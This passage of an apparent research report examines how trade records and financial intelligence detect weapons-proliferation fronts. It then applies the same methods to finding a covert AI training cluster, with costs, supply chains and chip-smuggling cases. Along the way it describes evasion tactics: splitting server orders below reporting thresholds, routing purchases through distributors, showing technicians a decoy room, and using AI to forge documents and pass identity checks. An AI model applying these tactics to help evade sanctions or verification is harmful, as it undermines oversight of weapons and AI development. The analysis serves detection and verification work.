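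The figure is a share of countries, not a detection rate, and a small island counts as much as a major financial centre. Assessors do not measure how many procurement payments banks miss, and a country could score well while its banks served unlisted fronts for a programme that the UN had never sanctioned. Some of the ratings are also old. The London think tank RUSI points out that the FATF does not revise them after the first evaluation, so the total may leave out later improvements. In the new round of evaluations, assessors will also examine how well countries assess their proliferation financing risks, according to the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025).

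### Will AI help the evaders more?

Arnold, a former member of the UN Panel on North Korea, argued in his May 2026 paper for RUSI that AI is helping evaders faster than it is helping banks. Evaders can use it to forge documents, run many more front companies than a small staff could manage, and learn which payments a bank's fixed rules will flag. Banks could use AI too, but privacy laws often stop them from pooling customer data, so each bank trains its systems on a small part of the relevant data. Some also hesitate to use a system whose decisions they cannot explain to a regulator.

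Much of Arnold's argument is a forecast. Most of the AI crimes he describes are ordinary fraud, although North Korean IT workers have used AI to write job applications and disguise their faces in interviews. In 2025 the FATF thought there was too little evidence on AI to draw conclusions. At the October 2026 summit, participants reported that people were already using AI to get past the identity checks banks make when opening accounts, which supports part of his argument.

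Better forgeries would probably matter most for letters of credit and licence applications, where someone reads the papers. On open account, the bank sees hardly any papers, and the greater danger is that fronts would stop making the small mistakes that give them away, such as sharing an address or completing a form badly. The Foreign Trade Bank's agents allegedly ran more than 250 companies without such help.

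Arnold recommends that governments let banks pool disguised transaction data to train detection systems, and give legal protection to banks that use systems they cannot fully explain. He also says regulators should require large banks to let certified outside testers regularly attack their screening systems, and cloud companies should have to verify who rents large amounts of computing power. He cites an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, where AI improved the detection of previously unseen criminal behaviour by 26 percent. But the experiment covered retail payments, and a company's payment for a machine tool may offer fewer patterns to learn from.

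### Why AI chips fall outside the definition

The FATF's definition of proliferation financing covers only weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. Paying for chips to train an AI model therefore falls outside it, even if the project is secret, unless the chips are for such a weapons programme. In 2025 the FATF recommended that it adopt an official definition within five years, but that definition would also concern weapons of mass destruction.

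A bank might still have to report the payment because of another offence. If the buyer lied about the end user to evade export controls, an American bank could report the payment using the 2023 keyword. It could also report suspected fraud or money laundering, and it would have to block the payment if the buyer was under sanctions. But if the buyer has broken no law, the bank has no crime to report, even if it has worked out what the chips are for.

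## How are suspects picked out of millions of trade records?

Banks see who paid whom but rarely what the money bought. Customs records show the goods, the sender and the receiver of each declared shipment. In some countries commercial services sell these records, so researchers outside government can search them for front companies that no authority has listed. C4ADS, the group that traced Hongxiang from a list of ships, searched more than four million records in this way for its work on Pakistan, and the US government put some of the companies it identified on an export control list. But fronts are so rare among importers that even an accurate test flags mostly innocent companies. Analysts therefore start from known offenders, which makes the method much weaker against a network that nobody has noticed.

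### From raw records to a short list

Godsey and Lincy (2017), in *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, distinguish statistical data, which give the total flow of a type of goods, from transactional data, which describe individual shipments. Only transactional data name the companies involved. An analyst who has them works roughly in this order:

1. Collect shipment records, company registers and lists of known offenders. By 2020 C4ADS held more than 750 million rows of trade data.
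2. Clean the records. The Pakistani data came in 46 files, which C4ADS had to put into one format. It also converted the addresses to map coordinates so that it could find companies on the same site.
3. Resolve entities, as C4ADS did with the two versions of Hong Xiang 66's name.
4. Build a graph, a network in which companies, people, addresses and telephone numbers are points, and shipments, directorships and other connections are lines.
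5. Mark the known offenders on the graph.
6. Score the companies near them by how many connections they have to offenders and how unusual each connection is.
7. Check the companies with the highest scores by hand, using registers, websites and other sources, and discard the mistakes.

Customs codes are too coarse for investigators to search for sensitive goods directly. Governments designed the codes for collecting tariffs, and Nelson explains in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods* that they almost never include the technical specifications that decide whether an item needs a licence. Depleted uranium has its own code, but most controlled goods share one with ordinary products. Traders also choose the code themselves, with little oversight. Nelson proposes training a model on past exports of controlled goods, which tend to sell in smaller quantities and at higher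 prices than other goods under the same code. A customs service could do this, but outside researchers rarely have the licensing data.

Many errors enter at the third step. A million records make about 500 billion possible pairs, too many to compare, so software first keeps only pairs that share something, such as part of a name or a passport number. It then classifies each remaining pair as a match or not, and groups the matches. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested the classification step on 755,540 labelled pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. On F1, a score that combines the share of a method's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds, a rule-based matcher scored 91.3 percent and the best language model 99.0 percent. A program that called every pair a match would have scored 87 percent, only about four points below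 the rule-based matcher. In one error, the rule-based matcher gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different fathers and identity numbers.

Software can also fail to connect two spellings of one name. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, invented bank customers based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, then searched for them with a standard method for matching similar names. The search found every customer whose name was exactly as listed, but only 69 percent of those with an Arabic name in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. When Huyut had language models review the matches, the models cleared many more innocent customers than a simple check of birth dates did, but also wrongly cleared about 2 percent of the listed people.

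### Linking an unknown importer to a listed firm

Suppose that Karim Instruments is on a US list for supplying a weapons laboratory. Northgate Trading, which is on no list, has begun to import vacuum pumps. Both companies are invented. Three points in the graph connect them:

| Point in the graph | Line to Karim Instruments | Line to Northgate Trading | Companies that share it with Northgate | Score |
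|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana Mirza | Director since 2014 | Director since 2023 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| A telephone number | On its shipping papers | On its company registration | 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| An office address | Registered office | Registered office | 300 | 1/300 = 0.003 |

This simple scoring rule gives each shared item one point, divided by the number of companies that share it with Northgate. The address adds almost nothing because it belongs to a filing agent with hundreds of clients, like the company-secretary firms that C4ADS found in Hong Kong. Northgate scores about 1.25 in total, while a company that shared only the address would score 0.003.

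An analyst would then check whether the two directors called Sana Mirza are the same woman, perhaps by comparing dates of birth in the register. If they are different women, the only link left is the telephone number, and the telephone company may have given Karim's old number to a new customer. If they are the same woman, she may have written her own number on both companies' forms, and the rule would have counted one fact twice. Even a real connection between the companies would not show that the pumps went to the laboratory.

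### Pakistan's suppliers and their other customers

*Trick of the Trade* (Margolin, 2020) describes a graph in which the main connections are shipments. C4ADS started with names from US and Japanese export control lists and searched for them in trade records from 2016 to 2019, allowing for different spellings. Companies that buy for Pakistan's nuclear programme tend to buy similar goods from the same foreign suppliers, so C4ADS then looked for other Pakistani companies that used those suppliers.

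| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pakistani companies already known to buy for the programme | 55 |
| Foreign companies that had supplied any of them | 955 |
| All companies in the network, including the suppliers' other Pakistani customers | 3,080, connected by 35,872 shipments |
| Foreign companies that had supplied at least two of the 55 | 33 |
| Unlisted Pakistani companies that C4ADS judged high risk | 46 |

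Besides the 55 and their 955 suppliers, the network contains about 2,070 companies. C4ADS singled out roughly one in 45 of these after looking at what they bought, where they were and who else they dealt with. A chart in C4ADS's next study wrongly labels all 3,080 companies "new entities of concern in Pakistan", because the total includes foreign suppliers and the companies C4ADS started from.

One of the 33 main suppliers was Sunton Tech, an electronics seller in Hong Kong that no government had listed. It had supplied at least seven companies on the US list. One of them, an alias of an organisation that the US had listed for buying missile and drone technology, received at least 60 shipments. Sunton Tech also sent at least ten shipments to Innovative Equipment, one of the 46 high-risk companies. Innovative Equipment had given an address it shared with the Civil Works Organization, which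 a German court had linked in 1993 to purchases for A.Q. Khan's laboratory. The shared address would be weak evidence by itself, especially after so long, but it is more persuasive alongside the company's link to Sunton Tech.

C4ADS could not say that any of these shipments was illegal, because it had no access to export licences and the descriptions of goods were too vague. It also warned that the analysts' final checks remove some false alarms but cannot recover a front company that an earlier stage missed.

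### Two machine-learning tools

This work took a lot of time, so C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, tried to automate parts of it. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes two tools.

One tool finds more shipments by companies already on a list. It is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts records through a series of simple tests. The trees use the address, the goods and the trading partners as well as the importer's name, so the model can recognise a listed company even if a clerk has misspelt its name. It found 12,000 shipments that a search by name had missed, about doubling the number flagged, and saved 200 hours of analysts' time. In one batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts checked these in about an hour and judged only two to be mistakes. However,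 the model did badly at finding companies that were not already on the list.

The other tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The team trained it on shipments by companies with no reported connection to the weapons programme, so it became good at rebuilding ordinary trade. They then ran it on all 4.3 million rows and measured the difference between each original and its rebuilt version. A large difference meant the shipment was unlike the ordinary trade in the training data. Analysts compared the unknown shipments that the network rebuilt worst with those of known offenders, and identified 50 leads.

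One lead was a company about half an hour's drive from a laboratory and enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, valves, heat exchangers and measuring instruments, but the analysts could find no trace of its business online or in company registers. The supplier method had missed it because it had no recorded trade with a known offender. The US Commerce Department later acted against two of the company's foreign suppliers for proliferation. This is the best example in either study of analysts finding a new suspect through trade records, although they already knew about the weapons programme and the location of its plants.

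An autoencoder can miss a front company that is not yet under suspicion, because the company's shipments are part of the "ordinary" training data and the autoencoder may learn to rebuild them well. It may also flag a rare but lawful purchase, such as a hospital's first scanner, because it can have trouble rebuilding unusual records.

### How far the listings confirm the results

During the research, the Commerce Department added to its export control list at least ten companies that the two methods had identified, but NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* gives the number as "as many as ten". Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) attributes six to the supplier method and four to the autoencoder, and reports that screening of the autoencoder's results led to the four listings. Arterburn and colleagues claim only that the listings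 happened during the project.

The listings are good evidence that the methods work if the department reached the same names by itself, but weaker evidence if it was following up C4ADS's leads. The autoencoder's other leads may be innocent companies or fronts the department has not acted on. Nobody has a complete list of Pakistan's fronts, so the share the studies found is unknown.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Physics Today that buyers who knew about the technique could change their behaviour to avoid it. He also thought the study had not made clear that the benefits outweighed the costs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the same contest as a race between technologies that help hide a weapons programme and those that help find one. In its simulations, uneven progress between the two makes it increasingly uncertain whether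 anyone would detect a secret programme. The simulations do not measure which side is actually ahead.

Researchers have also applied anomaly detection to other kinds of illegal trade. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) searched 100,000 records of trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer and selected 1,288 shipments for priority checks. The study presents these as statistical findings that customs and chemical experts would have to examine before anyone could call a shipment illegal.

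### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 importers, of which 100 are fronts. A test catches 90 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 fronts, but 1 percent of the 999,900 innocent importers is 9,999 companies. Of the 10,089 companies on the analysts' desks, fewer than 1 percent are fronts. (A test that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99 percent of importers, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a test.)

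Now suppose the analysts look for another sign, which 80 percent of fronts and 2 percent of other importers show. If it is independent of the test, 72 of the 90 fronts remain, along with about 200 of the 9,999 innocent companies. About 26 percent of the remaining companies are fronts, and a small team could check the false alarms by hand. However, the two checks together miss 28 of the 100 fronts.

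The same result follows from the odds. Before any test, the odds that an importer is a front are 1 to 9,999. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by its rate among fronts divided by its rate among other importers:

(1 / 9,999) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.80 / 0.02) = (1 / 9,999) × 90 × 40 ≈ 0.36

Odds of 0.36 to 1 are a probability of about 26 percent. The multiplication is valid only if innocent companies that show one sign are no more likely than other innocent companies to show the other.

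Real signs are seldom independent in this way. A new trading company in a free zone may share an address with hundreds of others, have no website, describe its goods vaguely and buy from a few wholesalers. These could all be signs of a front, but they are also typical of small new traders. Suppose the extra sign is rare among importers in general, but 40 percent of the innocent companies that failed the test show it. About 4,000 innocent companies would then remain, and the extra sign would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 40.

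| Companies remaining | Fronts | Innocent importers | Share that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the test | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After an independent extra sign | 72 | about 200 | 26% |
| After an extra sign that usually accompanies the first | 72 | about 4,000 | 1.8% |

Two computer models can overlap in the same way. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* (2021) trained two models on one official list of tax evaders. Out of about 7.6 million taxpayers, one model flagged 149,921 and the other 128,227, with 43,650 in common. Two unrelated models would have agreed on only about 2,500. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from real evaders whom both models recognised. The study gives the shared names more weight on the grounds that two methods found them independently. But both models learned from the same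 list, which the study acknowledges biases them towards the kinds of evasion the authorities already knew about.

### The need for a starting point

The arithmetic also explains why C4ADS began with known offenders. In the example, one in 10,000 importers is a front, but the share is probably much higher among companies that buy from an offender's suppliers. If it were one in 50, then even without any extra sign, about 65 percent of the companies flagged by the same test would be fronts.

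However, this search only covers the connections of known offenders. Governments may not know every front company, or may keep some names secret to protect an investigation. C4ADS dealt only with unknown companies inside known weapons programmes, and Margolin expects an unknown programme to be much harder to detect. A new covert AI project that used new companies and suppliers would be similarly hard to detect, at least until one of its buyers made a mistake.

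Other public records can sometimes take the place of a list of buyers. India has few listed buyers, so C4ADS used more than 40,000 public tenders, in which nuclear sites advertise what they want to buy. It identified 222 companies that had won contracts at sites outside IAEA inspection. Seven of them had supplied a uranium enrichment plant called the Rare Materials Plant. Their orders from the plant came to about $1.5 million, while they imported goods worth about $51 million between January 2017 and July 2019. Most of those imports were presumably for other customers, so an analyst who has identified a supplier still has to work out which shipments were for the plant. The method also depends on public tenders, which a secret project is unlikely to issue.

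The method also works only where analysts can get shipment records. Pakistan's and India's were available, but a government can stop publishing such data or remove the useful details. Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026), who track sanctioned goods entering Russia, have no Russian customs data from May 2024 onwards, and the earlier data leave out trade within Russia's customs union with its neighbours. Mirror statistics, the trade figures reported by partner countries, can partly fill such gaps. In *The Eurasian Roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found exports to Russia's neighbours that those countries never recorded as imports. However, national totals do not name the companies responsible.

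## What would a covert AI project have to buy, and which purchases would stand out?

C4ADS could search Pakistan's imports because it already knew what the nuclear programme needed and who had supplied it. Nobody has a comparable list for a covert AI project. Since 2024 several researchers have suggested using financial intelligence (information on payments, accounts and ownership gathered to discover hidden activity) to check that countries comply with a future agreement limiting AI, but they have written very little about how this would work. Pricing the goods for one large cluster gives a better idea of the difficulty. Very few companies make the chips, but the buyers are mostly ordinary companies.

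### Financial intelligence in the proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centres and training runs. One of them, financial intelligence, gets three short paragraphs. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers, and compare the results with customs data. As a precedent, the paper cites a bank's report to the US authorities in the early 2010s, which led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

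The precedent is fairly weak because a bribe is itself a crime, while a payment for AI servers is usually legal, and because one success doesn't show how many schemes the banks missed. Wasil and colleagues are more specific about customs data, which they treat as a separate method. They would count it as a sign of a violation if a region imported far more high-performance chips than its declared data centres needed. They add that a country could get around this check by making chips at home or using older ones.

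Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate financial intelligence as highly feasible and think governments could set it up in under a year. They reason that AI projects are very expensive and might leave a substantial money trail, and they suggest watching purchases of raw materials, chips and other data centre components. But a "High" rating means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. The rating covers how soon governments could start looking, not how many projects they would find. The only earlier work Scher and Thiergart cite for the method is the paper by Wasil and colleagues.

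Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found financial intelligence only in these same two papers. They classed it as a way to keep new chips out of uncontrolled hands, but not as a way to find a hidden data centre that already has its chips.

Their count leaves out some related ideas in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They also suggest collecting public statements and private documents from data centre suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. However, they list both ideas among 15 supplementary mechanisms that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent even when governments implement them well.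 They still see some use for these mechanisms, because a state that evades one check may expose itself to another. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with the experience, and someone there could reveal the project.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for monitoring the black market in chips, including the repair trade, and interviewing hardware vendors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms but mentions financial intelligence only briefly, as a way to detect chip rentals or hiring by targets already known to be high-risk. To find unknown projects, Scher relies on informants, intercepted communications and public sources. Scher also judges AI research harder to detect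 than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

None of these proposals specifies which banks would report, above what amount, who would read the reports or how many false alarms to expect. *Signals in the Noise: Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for AI Loss of Control Detection* (2026), which shares only its main title with the C4ADS study, argues that the gap is conceptual rather than methodological, because analysts have long used procurement records and budgets to detect fraud but nobody treats them as relevant to AI safety. A method is probably missing too. C4ADS trained and checked its models on companies that governments had already listed. There is no list of covert AI projects, so nobody could measure how often a similar model was wrong.

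### The list for 100,000 H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. A project that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents could buy 12,500 servers with eight H100s each. The reseller SabrePC offers such a server from about $253,000 on its web page *NVIDIA HGX Solutions*. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the price at $250,000 to $320,000 for 2026.

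Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion is for everything except the computing hardware. At that rate, the non-computing costs for 130 MW would be about $1.8 billion. A 2026 figure from the broker Groww's newsletter, *Everything that is built around the chips*, would make them about $1.5 billion.

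The total in the table is Epoch AI's figure, and the smaller items come from a breakdown by the investment firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's total is lower, at $35 billion per gigawatt, so the individual amounts are rough. The numbers of sellers and buyers are also rough judgements.

| Item | Approximate cost | Who sells it | Innocent buyers |
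|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 eight-chip servers | $3.1–4.0 billion | One chip designer; dozens of server makers and resellers | Thousands: cloud companies, AI developers, banks, universities |
| Switches, cables, network cards | $0.8–1.0 billion, some of it already in the server price | Nvidia and a few rivals, often through the server seller | Every large AI data centre |
| Transformers | $230 million | A few large makers, many small ones | Thousands of utilities and factories |
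| Generators and turbines | $270 million | A few makers of large turbines, such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova; many makers of small generators | Thousands of utilities, hospitals and factories |
| Battery backup | $180 million | Perhaps a dozen large makers | Thousands of hospitals, banks and telephone companies |
| Cooling | $180 million | Dozens, including Vertiv and Schneider Electric | Many thousands of offices, hospitals and hotels |
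| Land, buildings and other equipment | $1 billion | Local owners; many contractors | Anyone building a warehouse or factory |
| Electricity | $77 million a year | Usually one local utility | Hundreds of smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines |
| Training data | No standard price; much of it is free online | Publishers, websites, data-labelling firms | AI developers and search companies |
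| Staff | $150 million a year | Perhaps tens of thousands of suitable people | AI companies |

The electricity figure follows a cost model by Epoch AI in assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads. The staff figure assumes 300 people at $500,000 each. For comparison, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding people at Microsoft.

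Building and equipping the cluster would cost between $5.8 billion and $6.9 billion on these figures, or about $5.7 billion at Epoch AI's average rate. A buyer in China would probably pay more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of filling a 400 MW Chinese data centre with Nvidia's own eight-chip H200 servers, which works out at about $465,000 per server. At that price, 12,500 servers would cost $5.8 billion, not including the building.

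Newer chips would make the purchase smaller. Exxact, another reseller, has priced a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $413,000. If each B300 did the work of 2.5 H100s, the project would need 5,000 servers, costing $2.1 billion and drawing about 77 MW. An investigator looking for 12,500 H100 servers or a 130 MW power connection could therefore miss the project.

Some prohibited research would need little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100s make up one server, which costs about a quarter of a million dollars. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s, so a bank enforcing it would have to notice purchases as small as about half a million dollars.

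The project could also rent computing hardware from a cloud company. Epoch AI's older model put the full yearly cost of owning H100 systems at $10.8 million per megawatt, or $1.4 billion for 130 MW. A cloud company would presumably charge more than its own costs, so a year's rent might be a quarter of the price of building. The records would be a contract and monthly bills, because the cloud company would already own all the equipment in the table.

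### Chips compared with centrifuge parts

The AI project can buy finished machines from a catalogue, whereas Khan's network had to spread the million parts of Libya's order over workshops in several countries because nobody sold a finished centrifuge. One seller can supply most of the computing equipment. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* lists complete racks and clusters, including switches and cabling. The project therefore doesn't need a coordinator like Tahir to manage suppliers who must not learn what they are making. But it would spend 30 to 60 times what Libya was thought to have paid Khan, without adjusting for inflation.

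The supply of chips is much more concentrated than the supply of centrifuge parts ever was. Khan had a list of nearly 100 suppliers, and if one refused to sell he could try another. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, because it would have to be so large and complex.

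This lets investigators start from the total number of chips produced and subtract those they can account for, which they could never do with centrifuges. Epoch AI has tried something similar using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies, Chinese owners and unknown parties. Most of these owners are probably innocent, but a covert cluster of 100,000 chips would be only about 2 percent of that remainder. The chipmakers' sales records would presumably help trace more of these chips, at least to the first buyer.

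Concentration helps much less once the chips are on general sale. Some centrifuge parts, such as finished rotors, have no real use outside an enrichment plant, and few organisations run one. The 20.2 million AI chips, by contrast, would fill about 200 clusters of the size in the table, nearly all of them presumably lawful. Engineers could examine the wall thickness of Iraq's aluminium tubes and argue about what the tubes were for. Examining a server would not reveal its purpose, because one that trains a secret model is identical to one a hospital uses to read scans.

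By the odds calculation used for front companies, buying AI servers would be a reasonably good sign of a covert project in a company that sells furniture, but it wouldn't help identify one among data centre operators, since they all buy them.

### What might look wrong

If banks had to report every payment above a certain amount for AI hardware, the project could avoid being reported by splitting its purchase, and almost all the reports would be about lawful purchases. With a limit of $10 million, and at SabrePC's price, it could place 321 orders of up to 39 servers each, much as Iraq bought its power supplies in small lots from seven companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, which is more than $400 billion a year. If only a tenth of that moved in payments of $20 million, banks would file over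 2,000 reports a year.

The size of the site would not give it away either, since a utility that received a request for 130 MW would have no particular reason to suspect a secret AI project. Five data centres of at least one gigawatt were due to open in 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and each is more than seven times as large as this one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

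A mismatch between two purchases would be more informative than either purchase alone. The servers in the table need a little over 10 kilowatts each. Suppose a company tells its supplier that all 12,500 are for one data centre, but the site has only 40 MW available for servers. The site could run fewer than 4,000, so the company must have put the rest somewhere else, left them in storage or sold them. A building described as a warehouse would also be suspicious if it had a large substation and cooling for 130 MW. Department of Energy experts used similar reasoning about Iraq when they asked why it was buying tubes without the other parts of a centrifuge.

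The two records are hard to compare because different people hold them. The server seller knows how many machines it delivered, and the utility knows how much power it agreed to supply, but neither has a routine reason to ask the other. Collecting suppliers' documents, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would help more here than collecting bank data, since a bank transfer to a builder rarely includes the size of the substation.

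Bernstein describes large-scale power equipment as a bottleneck, so a covert project would probably have to order transformers and turbines well before it needed them. Servers can arrive quickly. Supermicro's web page for an eight-chip B300 server, *AS -8126GS-NB3RT-01-G2 8U Rackmount H14 DP Gold Series GPU SuperServer*, gives a delivery time of two to three weeks after the company verifies the order. Investigators who watched only the chips might learn of the site only just before it opened. The same page lists on-site service as compulsory, so a technician should at some point see where the server is. A front company could show the technician a real server room and move the machines later, but it would have to rent the room.

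Spending on data and staff is a poor way to find a covert project. A project can download much of its training text for free and may license the rest in the ordinary way. To a bank, its salaries would look like those of any technology company that pays its engineers well, though few people have the skills and Scher expects that hiring could show up in financial intelligence. Former colleagues would be more likely than a bank to notice where 300 specialists had gone.

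### Where the money comes from

The money has to reach the project before it can spend it, and the records of this depend on who is paying.

| Source of money | What records it leaves | Who holds them | When it crosses a foreign bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Share register, investment agreements, transfers | The company, its investors and their banks | If an investor pays from abroad |
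| Loan | Credit file, list of collateral, repayments | The lender | If the lender is foreign or the loan is in a foreign currency |
| State grant or secret budget | Budget entry, treasury payment | The government behind the project | Usually never |
| Transfer within a conglomerate | Internal accounts, loans between subsidiaries | The group's accountants and auditors | If the money moves between subsidiaries in different countries |

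A loan probably leaves the most useful records. A bank that lends billions wants to know what the borrower will buy, and it may take the servers as collateral and send someone to count them. Investors in a private company ask questions too, although they may already know about the covert project and help hide it. A new company with no products would struggle to raise $6 billion from outsiders without any of them talking.

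An existing technology group could hide the spending much more easily. At Epoch AI's average cost, the cluster would cost 13 percent as much as a one-gigawatt data centre, and a company building such a data centre could pass off the extra spending as an overrun. Auditors might ask about it, but they check whether the accounts are accurate, and the server purchase would be genuine. Outsiders would see even less of a state's spending because most of the money would stay in the country's own banks, as it does with weapons programmes.

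Iran avoided banks by using cash when it bought from Khan's network, but a state under sanctions could not easily buy the cluster that way, because $6 billion in $100 notes weighs about 60 tonnes. Stolen cryptocurrency is a more realistic source of funds. The Bybit theft alone would cover about a quarter of the cluster's cost if North Korea could turn all of it into money that a server company would accept.

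Some of the spending will probably go abroad even if the funding is domestic. Servers and networking make up about 70 percent of the cluster's construction cost, and most countries have to import them. Land, building work, electricity and wages are mostly local. A state that builds such a cluster from new chips is therefore more exposed to foreign banks than the mature weapons programmes Brewer described.

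How much a foreign bank learns depends on who imports the servers. If the project orders them directly, the bank sees the name of the project or its front company next to a chip seller's. If the project buys from a distributor in its own country, it pays in local currency through a local bank. The distributor then pays the foreign manufacturer for many customers' orders together, so the foreign bank sees a routine payment from a well-known distributor.

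## What has tracing found in the trade in smuggled AI chips?

The distributor in the last example obscures its customers only because it combines their orders. In the smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026, US prosecutors describe resellers and trading companies that hid Chinese buyers on purpose. These cases are the closest thing to a real test of whether anyone can trace AI hardware through its records. Investigators, researchers and journalists have identified many sellers and middlemen, some of the buyers and at least one large data centre, but none of the cases has exposed an AI project whose existence was secret.

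### What China may buy legally

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covers Hong Kong, servers that contain the chips, and re-exports, so a trader in Malaysia who forwards a server to Shanghai without a licence breaks US law even if the sale to Malaysia was lawful. The controlled chips include Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China (CyberScoop, *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*), and the US now allows such sales (The Wire China, *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*). Exporters still need a licence for each buyer, and institutions linked to the Chinese military are unlikely to get one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities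 performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Blackwell chips, including the B200, still cannot be exported to China without a licence.

The H200 decision makes smuggling harder to recognise. An H200 in a Chinese data centre used to be good evidence that someone had broken a rule, but an investigator now has to find out whether that chip had a licence.

### The three pathways in *Covert Compute*

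*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records to study how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Each type of record revealed a different part of the trade.

| Pathway | What C4ADS found | How close it comes to the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | The records name the institution, but not how its supplier got the chips |
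| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China worth about $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | Trade data give a destination; the receiver may be another trader |
| Companies with hidden owners | Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of goods from 2022 to 2025 | The evidence stops at the importer and its possible owners |

The university purchases are the most complete example of the three. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and C4ADS calls the sellers "uncredentialed companies". Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. But 56 chips would fill only seven of the eight-chip servers priced earlier, enough for a research group but far too few to train a leading AI model.

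The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one such server. C4ADS found the same pattern of movement repeatedly, which makes an innocent explanation less likely than it would be for a single odd shipment. It still says only that chips "likely" reach Chinese users through the three pathways. As with Pakistan's imports, customs records can show that goods arrived but not who used them.

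Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of goods, and the other two findings together come to about a third of one percent of that. Its imports cost more than the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. But C4ADS does not claim that the goods went on to China. It found a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to the country. Megaspeed was also a known suspect by then. Bloomberg and *The New York Times* had called it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and US authorities were already examining it.

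C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It had only about six months of procurement records. It also counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so a seller who wrote "computer parts" on the customs form would not have appeared in the results.

### Buyers who advertise

C4ADS could read about these purchases in Chinese government records because public bodies in China publish many of their tenders and contracts. A Chinese university that buys a restricted chip presumably breaks no Chinese law, so it has little reason to hide the purchase from its own authorities.

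C4ADS (2024) had already used this method to support a *New York Times* investigation, reviewing more than 100,000 procurement documents and identifying 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. Some of the records were notices that named Nvidia products and had appeared on the Chinese military's own procurement channels.

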